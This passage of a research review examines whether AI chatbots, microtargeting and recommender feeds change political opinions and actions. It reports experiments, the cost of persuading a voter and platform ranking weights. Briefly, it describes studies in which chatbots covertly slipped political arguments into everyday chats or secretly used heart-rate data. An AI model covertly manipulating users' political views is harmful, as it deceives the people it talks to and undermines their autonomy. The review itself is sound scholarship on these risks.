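Most of the effect had worn off when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign that wanted to sway an election this way would probably have to reach voters shortly before they voted or keep talking to them, though it is not known whether repeated conversations would sustain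 the effect.

### Against campaign advertisements

Champion debaters are a demanding comparison, but campaigns mostly use advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with short campaign videos in two American survey experiments with 19,145 participants.

Conversations with AI added 20.3 percentage points to support for charging undocumented immigrants the same lower tuition as state residents, while a video added 13.5. Conversations also raised opposition to a $15 minimum wage by 13.6 points. A technical fault kept the video in that experiment from playing, so the researchers adapted the video figure, 5.9 points, from an earlier study. Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments, and Grok was generally the least. The conversations had more effect per person than the videos,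 but they also took much more time. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot.

Both issues were policies, and opinions of famous politicians seem harder to shift. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment on the 2024 presidential election in which a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

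Chen and colleagues' results also complicate the explanation that chatbots persuade by supplying information. The researchers reused the levers study's instruction to focus on facts and found that it did not make chatbots more persuasive overall. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In an exploratory analysis of the transcripts, chatbots that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive.

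The findings may be compatible, because a chatbot can make many claims without citing a source for any of them, and Chen and colleagues rated the emphasis on evidence without counting claims. The best evidence that volume matters is still the experiment that slowed the AI down. But that experiment changed the length of replies, their speed and the number of claims at once, so it cannot show which of the three mattered. It seems fairly safe to say that supplying a lot of material quickly helps to change opinions. It is likely but less certain that the facts themselves cause the change.

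### From opinions to actions

Changing people's answers on a questionnaire gives someone power only if those people also act differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Beforehand, some participants discussed the petition with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign, while the control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

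Persuasive conversations raised the petition-signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects, but in the second experiment opinion changed only slightly, with support for the petition rising by 0.15 standard deviations.

The researchers then tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight sets of instructions in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but both are imprecise. With 15 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Because the figures compare versions of the chatbot rather than individual people, they do not show that those who signed had kept their old opinions.

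The results for information are clearer. In the first experiment, the chatbots that participants said they had learned more from also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.87), but they did not increase signing more (−0.15). In the second, telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an approach that combined several techniques.

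A likely reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition. Many of them had presumably thought little about the subject, so each new claim was another chance to hear something that mattered to them. The extra signatures came mainly from people who were already sympathetic. Someone who has favoured nuclear disarmament for years gains little from another argument for it, but may never have got round to signing anything. Like the New York students who meant to renew their financial aid, she may just need a reminder. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is plausible but still needs to be tested separately.

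Information about an act can help prompt people to do it. In the last part of the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the option to donate some of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. The researchers did not slow the AI down in this experiment, so it is unclear whether volume mattered here as it did for opinions.

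Signing a petition and giving away part of an unexpected £1 are easy, and these experiments did not test anything as hard as voting for a different party or joining a strike. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign has to pay to reach people before it can persuade them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. In each case, the calculation is

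cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those reached who change their minds.

For advertisements, the researchers used a price of $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. In their survey experiment, a video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. Viewers at home are less attentive than paid participants, so the researchers assumed the real effect would be 1% as large, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At 5 cents a view, persuading one person would cost $100.

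The researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. Each conversation cost $3.68, including computing. They assumed that the full 5-point effect would carry over to the real world, so that one conversation in 20 would persuade someone. That puts the cost of persuading one person at $74. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through a paid survey site reduced it to $48.

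The comparison therefore counts only 1% of advertisements' effect but all of chatbots', as the researchers acknowledge. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts, and the median was 14%. At 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. Applying the same 14% to chatbots would raise their cost to between about $340 and $530. People who choose to chat are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to end, so treating the two equally may understate chatbots' effect. Still, we cannot tell from these figures which method is cheaper. In the 2026 benchmark, the newer models outperformed advertisements by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.3, which is small compared with this uncertainty.

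The other difficulty is reaching enough people. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (fewer than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The survey site had about 110,000 active American users, and if all of them took part, about 5,500 voters would be persuaded. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 of them, even if only a pessimistic 1% took part.

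Millions of people start conversations with popular chatbots every day, so the companies that own them do not have to buy conversations. Few of those people come to discuss politics, though, and a chatbot that waits for a chance to bring it up may have little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a chatbot that slipped arguments into everyday conversations for eight weeks shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

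## Does knowing a person make a message more persuasive?

Knowing a person sometimes makes a message more persuasive, but usually not by much. In one large experiment on political advertisements, choosing the message by a single fact about the recipient, such as party, raised its effect by up to 70%. Using more facts about the recipient did not raise it further. When AI systems write a different message for each person, most experiments find little or no gain over a good message written for everyone.

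Personalisation means fitting a message to information about its recipient. Microtargeting means using several personal attributes to choose which message each narrow group or individual receives.

### When targeting pays

Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience with two types of people. The table shows how many points each message moves each type.

| | Type 1 (60% of people) | Type 2 (40% of people) | Average |
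|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Message B | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

If a campaign knows nothing about individuals, it should send everyone message A, for an average of 3.4 points. If it knows everyone's type, it can send A to type 1 and B to type 2, for an average of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 points, or 35% more.

Real campaigns have to guess. Suppose this one classifies each person correctly with probability *p* and always sends the message that matches its guess. Type 1 people then move by 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) points on average, and type 2 people by 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*). Weighted by the size of the two groups, the total is

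0.6(2 + 3*p*) + 0.4(1 + 3*p*) = 1.6 + 3*p*.

At *p* = 0.6 this equals 3.4, so a campaign that classifies 60% of people correctly gains nothing from targeting. Below 60%, it would do better to send everyone A. Facebook Likes can be used to place people in the correct half of the population on a personality trait with roughly 63% accuracy. At 63%, the campaign would gain only 0.09 points from targeting.

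Accurately predicting a person's type helps only if different messages work best on different types. If message A worked better than B on both types, everyone should receive A, and even knowing each person's type perfectly would not help.

The apparent gain from targeting also depends on the comparison. Perfect targeting beats the best single message by 35%, a message picked at random (3.1 points) by 48%, and sending each person the wrong message (1.6 points) by 188%. Only the 35% measures what a campaign gains from knowing individuals, because a campaign without personal data could still test both messages on a sample and send everyone the better one.

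### Cambridge Analytica and personality

Much of the fear of microtargeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a New York audience that year that the company had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In 2018 newspapers revealed that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of them without their consent.

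The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reported in October 2020 that the company had built its models mostly with off-the-shelf tools and that some of its staff worried about their leaders' public claims of influence. The investigators examined how the firm handled data but did not measure whether its advertisements changed any votes. The affair therefore provides almost no evidence about persuasion, though it is strong evidence of data misuse. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) concluded from a field experiment on digital campaign advertising that even large campaigns of this kind probably have modest effects on who turns out in presidential elections.

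*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on personality. Kosinski, who co-authored the 2013 study of Facebook Likes, never worked for Cambridge Analytica, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the team selected them by Likes that tend to go with a trait. For example, they used Likes of "Stargate" to find introverts and Likes of "Making People Laugh" to find extraverts.

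In the first campaign, the team advertised a British beauty retailer to 3.1 million women, with some advertisements designed for introverts and others for extraverts. Women who saw advertisements matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something, though no more likely to click. In the second campaign, the team promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness, the trait of preferring novelty to convention. Matching raised installations by 31%. The table gives purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the paper's counts.

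| Audience and product | Matching advertisement | Other advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, beauty products | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts, beauty products | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| High openness, crossword app | 478 | 537 |
| Low openness, crossword app | 956 | 415 |

Both headline figures compare matching advertisements with mismatched ones, which makes targeting look most effective. If the retailer had shown everyone the introverts' advertisement, it would have made about 13.6 sales per 100,000 in an evenly split audience. Matching made 15.1, an improvement of 11% rather than 54%. Even that improvement depends on extraverts buying more after seeing their own advertisement (14.4 sales per 100,000) than after seeing the introverts' (11.4), a difference that could be due to chance. For the crossword app, the advertisement designed for people low in openness did at least as well as the other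 advertisement with both groups, so targeting gained nothing over showing it to everyone.

A third campaign promoted a mobile game whose players were mostly introverts. A calm message ("Phew! Hard day?") brought in 15% more installations than the company's usual excited one. The campaign didn't test the messages on extraverts, so the calm one may have worked better regardless of personality.

The way Facebook delivers advertisements could also have skewed the results. An advertiser chooses the audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advertisement, favouring people it predicts will respond. If the software showed the advertisement designed for extraverts to the keenest shoppers among them, sales would rise even if personality made no difference. Dean Eckles and colleagues raised this objection soon after the study was published. In *Reply to Eckles et al*,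 Matz's team agreed that such software can undermine field studies in general but thought it highly unlikely to explain their results.

The problem affects most tests on advertising platforms. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) warns that platforms' own comparisons of two advertisements do not isolate the effect of the advertisement. It still recommends them to advertisers who only want to know which version will do best on the same platform with the same settings. A seller may not care whether a sale came from the wording or from the choice of viewers, but only an effect of the wording would show that knowing someone's personality makes a message more persuasive.

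### One fact or many

Survey experiments avoid the delivery problem because researchers randomly choose who sees which message. Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative one, which MIT News describes in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one of many videos about an immigration bill or a universal basic income, or were in a control group. The researchers then trained a model on the results to predict which video would work best on which people.

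In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants each saw the video with the best average result, a random video, or a video that the model chose for them based on one to four personal characteristics. When the model used one characteristic, such as party affiliation, its choice had up to 70% more effect than the video with the best average result, and using more characteristics did not improve on this. The advantage differed considerably between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

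These results fit the worked example well. A voter's party affects how she responds to political arguments, and campaigns can usually find it out, so *p* is high. Once a campaign knows her party, her age or moral values may reveal little more about which video will persuade her. The gain from sorting voters by party does little to concentrate power, because any competent campaign can do it.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether a longer list of facts about a person would help AI write more persuasive messages. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four American policy issues while participants waited, using up to nine facts about each person. Other participants received either a general message or one tailored to incorrect facts about them.

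The general messages moved opinion by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between the general and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. On two issues, however, the general message was clearly better. It moved opinion on sanctions against China by 11.9 points, compared with 7.3 for tailored messages, and support for NATO by 8.4 points, compared with 5.6. Each further fact about the person added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

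GPT-4 had correct information about people in this experiment, so misclassifying them cannot explain the failure. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may work on nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may have had a poor or stereotyped idea of what each group believes. The contrast with Tappin's experiment supports the second suggestion, because Tappin's model had learned from thousands of people's reactions to each video, while GPT-4 had to guess what would appeal to, say, a religious 50-year-old Republican.

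*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two experiments with 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in school classrooms. GPT-4's messages shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and tailoring them to the person's traits and beliefs made no clear difference. The researchers designed the experiments to detect differences of two points or more, so the result is evidence against a large advantage from tailoring. The experiments could still have missed a smaller but useful one, since a 50% gain on an effect of about three points is only 1.5 points.

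The levers study was large enough to detect smaller gains, and there personal information added less than half a point.

### Conversations and memory

Live debates looked like an exception until September 2026. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Compared with participants who debated a human without this information, those who debated GPT-4 with it had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards.

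Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An 81% increase in odds would raise a 30% chance to about 44%, which is a large effect but much smaller than an 81% increase in the number of people persuaded. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because the opponent both is an AI and has information about the person.

Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of personalisation. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference, with a *P* value of 0.04, meaning that chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time if personalisation made no difference. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in *Author Correction* that they had made a calculation error and that the correct value is 0.07. Their best estimate is that personalisation raised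 the odds by 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to +128%, so the data fit anything from no gain to more than a doubling. Human debaters given the same facts showed no detectable benefit.

Referring to people's lives can even make a message less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should adopt a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier. A chatbot then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. For some participants it explained these arguments through their job, studies or hobbies, and for some it used a warm tone with praise and emojis. The chatbot was most persuasive when it did neither. Personal references and warmth each made it less persuasive, although using both together restored much of the effect. The experiment tested only personal framing,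 and a system that used personal information to choose its arguments might be more persuasive.

All of these conversations were with a stranger, but commercial chatbots can now remember earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested the effect of this memory by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the previous days' conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

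As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice, mostly because they kept using it. Personalisation did not make them feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to follow its advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to sound personal were probably the cause, at least in that group. The questionnaire group largely caught up with the control group later in the week.

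Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed. Personal disclosures per conversation grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although participants did not report revealing more. The result was exploratory and the effect was small. If it holds up, a chatbot with memory would gradually collect better data than one without memory, and would not have to ask for it. The experiment did not test whether such data would help the chatbot change anyone's political opinions, and it lasted only five days, while people may use these products for years.

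### Advertisements and donations

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested AI personalisation on Meta's platforms rather than in a survey. They had language models write advertisements for a newspaper's travel article, aimed at women, men, adults under 25 or adults over 54. Some versions imitated the group's way of speaking, some added themes thought to appeal to it, and some emphasised relevant parts of the article. None of these strategies significantly raised the overall share of people who liked, shared, saved or commented. Imitating older people's way of speaking reduced that share among older adults.

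The test was small: each version reached about 2,500 people across the four groups, and about a fifth of them engaged, so it could easily have missed an improvement from 21% to 23%. Matz's team had needed millions of viewers to study rare purchases. The Meta experiment therefore rules out only large gains in engagement, and clicking "like" on a travel advertisement doesn't show that someone has changed their mind.

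Its clearer finding is that personalised text can change who sees a message, even when it doesn't make the message more convincing. The researchers ran advertisements without choosing an audience and observed whom Meta showed them to. With a picture and no text, 63% of the people reached were men. Text written in a style meant for women cut this to 54%. But two of the three styles meant for older people reduced older people's share of the audience from 14% to 8%, so the advertiser does not fully control the direction of the change.

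Donation experiments have given mixed results. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed participants short appeals for six cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or human writers tailored some appeals to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and others to someone with a different profile. In the first study, with 658 people, tailored appeals raised no more than general ones. In the second, with 642, tailored appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and general ones 11.1%.

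Both studies used the same AI appeals, but the human writers in the second study wrote for people like themselves and competed for a prize. That may explain the different result, but so may chance, since the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI writers in how much tailoring helped. The gain from tailoring was about a quarter of a cent per appeal. Because the appeals competed for the same ten cents, a tailored appeal could take money from another charity without making anyone more generous.

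### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Studies that ask people to rate messages tend to favour personalisation. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* estimated that matching political advertisements to readers' personalities would persuade an extra 2,490 people in every 100,000. It counted people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement's persuasiveness crossed the middle of a five-point scale, but someone can find an advertisement well made without changing her opinion. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that such advertisements keep their advantage even when a pop-up warns people about the targeting.

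Ratings do not reliably predict behaviour either. El Fraihi and colleagues also showed their advertisements to 800 survey participants. Men, women and young adults most often preferred the general version, yet it did no better on Meta. Older adults thought their peers would like the version that imitated their way of speaking, but that version reduced engagement.

The choice of comparison message explains more of the disagreement. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, used machine learning to choose among five advertisements against Joe Biden and compared its choices with advertisements chosen at random. A gain over random choice includes the benefit of dropping weak advertisements, which requires no personal data. Tappin's comparison with the best single video and Hackenburg and Margetts' comparison with a strong general message are stricter tests.

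General messages have also improved. A language model's best general argument already persuades a wide range of people, which leaves less for personalisation to add. In a conversation, a chatbot without a profile of the person can still tailor its arguments to her replies. That may be why demographic facts add so little there.

The third reason is the quality of the data. Most experiments used a few facts from a questionnaire, and Matz's team used a single Like per person. Such data reveal less about someone than a record of what they have read, bought and ignored. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a very small experiment, hints that richer data could matter. In it, 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset. In some conversations the chatbot secretly received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Participants moved towards its position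 in 25 of 47 conversations with these data and in 12 of 46 without.

But when the researchers withheld the measurements, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. Part of the difference may come from the instruction, and with 24 participants the estimate is very uncertain. The study is interesting mainly because it measured people's reactions as the argument unfolded, which a demographic profile cannot capture.

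### What public research has not tested

No public study has measured how much political persuasion improves when a persuader combines years of private behavioural data with continual experiments on the same people. A platform could randomly vary the arguments it shows each user, record which ones the user reads to the end, and update its estimate of what works on that user. Argyle and colleagues say their experiments leave open several possibilities, including that repeated exposure or hard-to-obtain personal information could make messages more persuasive.

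Sample size is one reason to take this possibility seriously. If half of *N* people receive a message and their answers have a standard deviation of σ, the estimated average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√*N*. The estimated difference between the message's effects on two equal halves of the population has a standard error twice as large, 4σ/√*N*. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore requires four times as many people, and detecting a difference half as large requires sixteen times as many.

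If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 2,200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. They need about 35,000 for the same chance of detecting that the effect is 1.5 points larger in one half of the population than in the other. Academic experiments with several messages and many attributes rarely have close to that many participants, so they could miss real differences that a platform with hundreds of millions of users would find. However, small differences are less useful to a persuader.

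Campaigns already run many experiments, but mostly to find messages that work in general. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. That is about 800 people per advertisement, far too few to learn which narrow groups respond best to each.

Political targeting is also harder to improve through feedback. David Rand, a co-author of Tappin's study, told MIT News that Facebook can learn whether someone bought a product after seeing an advertisement and keep improving its targeting, but that reliable information about attitudes and votes is much harder to get. The value of data to advertisers is easier to measure for purchases, so those results may be a poor guide to elections.

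A platform could run the missing test by dividing users at random into three groups. The first group would get messages chosen using each person's full history, the second would get messages chosen using one or two basic facts about each person, and the third would get the message that works best on people in general. Comparing the groups' opinions some weeks later would show how much the private data added. No company has published such a comparison for political opinions or votes.

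## How much do recommender systems change what people think and do?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders what each user sees in a feed, usually by predicted engagement. Companies that run feeds use these predictions to choose among other people's posts instead of writing their own messages. Experiments on real platforms show that ranking strongly affects what people see and how long they stay, but most found no effect on political opinions. The main exception, an experiment on X, found a modest shift and a reason earlier tests may have missed one.

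### How a feed is ranked

Elon Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the code that ranks posts on X, formerly Twitter, within seven days, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In notes updated that May, X (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. The system gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts that the user follows. To find others, it turns the user's history and every post into lists of numbers and picks the posts that match the user most closely.
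2. It removes posts that the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.
3. A model adapted from the language model Grok takes in the user's past likes, replies and shares. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability of 15 actions, such as liking, replying, watching a video, following the author or reporting the post.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
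5. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.
6. The user's response joins the history on which the next predictions depend.

The fourth step is

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ),

where wᵢ is the weight on action *i*. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a post that is likely to provoke them sinks.

Suppose only likes and replies count, and a like has a weight of 1. The table shows what happens to two posts when the company raises the weight on replies from 1 to 5.

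| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 1 | Score, reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Angry political post | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The order reverses once the weight on replies passes 3, even though the predictions stay the same. Twitter's real weights in 2023 favoured replies far more. The New York University research centre CSMaP reported in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered 75. With those weights on likes and replies, the angry post would outscore the photo by 0.83 to 0.32.

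X's 2026 code release does not appear to include the weights, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment by the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI. Outsiders can therefore see how X computes a score but not which behaviour adds most to it.

A company can change a weight in its recommender system for all users at once, without learning anything new about any of them. Researchers use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can change its users' behaviour by changing its algorithm.

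Ranking can also affect a whole population in ways that no individual would notice. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier findings that recommendations led individuals to explore more while concentrating total demand on fewer items. For example, if a hundred readers all discover the same author, who is new to each of them, each reads more widely than before, but more of their combined reading goes to one author. The evidence is mixed, however, and some field studies found that recommendations narrowed individuals' choices too.

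### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Nature, 2026) paid active American users of X to stay on one type of feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned users to the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

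About three-quarters of them had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. The study therefore contains two experiments. One measured the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the other measured the effect of switching it off among the remaining 3,759. The table shows how people who switched differed, in percentage points, from those who stayed on their original feed.

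| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for Republican priorities that runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. Switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards the other party. The shift seems to have occurred mostly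 among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back, as it should have if the algorithm influenced people only while they were using it. A lack of participants cannot explain this result, because the group that could switch it off was three times as large as the other group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this result to people continuing to follow accounts they discovered on the algorithmic feed. For example, a woman who follows her friends and a few newspapers might switch to the algorithmic feed and start following a conservative activist she finds there. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. Users who had spent years on the algorithmic feed already followed such accounts, so they kept seeing posts from them during their seven weeks without the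 algorithm.

To check this, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the study. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60%, higher for those assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed. The algorithm doesn't select posts in the chronological feed, so the difference came from the accounts people followed.

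The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. The researchers knew which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who had started on the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. People who started on that feed had also turned off the default, and may react differently from those who never did. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

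About 21% of American adults say they use X, according to a Pew survey that the philosopher Belén Laspra cites in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). If all of them moved as much as the study's participants did, the national figure for Republican priorities would rise by about one point (0.21 × 4.7). The direct effect is probably smaller, because the participants were active users and most people on X already had the algorithm on. But Laspra also points out that journalists and politicians use X heavily, so its effects may reach people who never open it.

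### Meta's election experiments

Three years before the X experiment, academics and Meta researchers ran similar tests during the 2020 American presidential election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied about 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The researchers moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions did not detectably change.

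The same team also removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. These people saw much less political news and knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not change, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). In another experiment in the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates or polarisation.

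A fourth experiment tested whether feeds polarise people by surrounding them with those who agree with them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) found that the median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups on their own political side, and 14.7% from the other side. The researchers then ranked like-minded sources lower for some of 23,377 volunteers, which cut those sources' share of the feed from about 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

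That limit is about as large as the effect found on X. An experiment that can rule out only effects above 0.12 would not reliably detect a slightly smaller one, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Neither project found a change in hostility towards the other party. All four Meta experiments also took something away from people who were already using the platforms, much like the half of the X experiment that found no effect.

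Politics also made up only 6.9% of the posts that the median Facebook user saw, so even a large change in ranking affected few political posts.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues criticised the design of the Meta project in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, some of them to reduce misinformation. These changes altered the algorithmic feed, in which Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% in the same period.

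For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 59. Undoing a 24% reduction would raise that to roughly 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), so the algorithmic feed would contain 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, rather than 41% fewer. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so the real correction could be larger or smaller.

The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, and does not show that Guess and colleagues missed a change in opinions. But it shows that a platform can alter an experiment while it is running. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis, but Meta still controlled the feed. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its algorithm. They argue that laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act could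 help researchers audit platforms independently, if properly enforced.

Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand people cannot measure an algorithm's effect on public life as a whole, because everyone else's feeds stay the same. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm ranks angry posts highly, and newspapers report on those posts, both the treatment and control groups are affected, so comparing them does not reveal this effect.

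### Hostile posts and partisan videos

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in Science in 2025) describes a more targeted experiment on X that changed only the position of hostile political posts. The researchers ran the study without X's cooperation. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and reordered it within seconds.

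A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. The reordering lasted a week in the summer of 2024, during the election campaign.

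Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the opposing party. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Participants answered the day after the experiment ended, so it is unknown how long the effect lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people used the feed, but not in the final survey.

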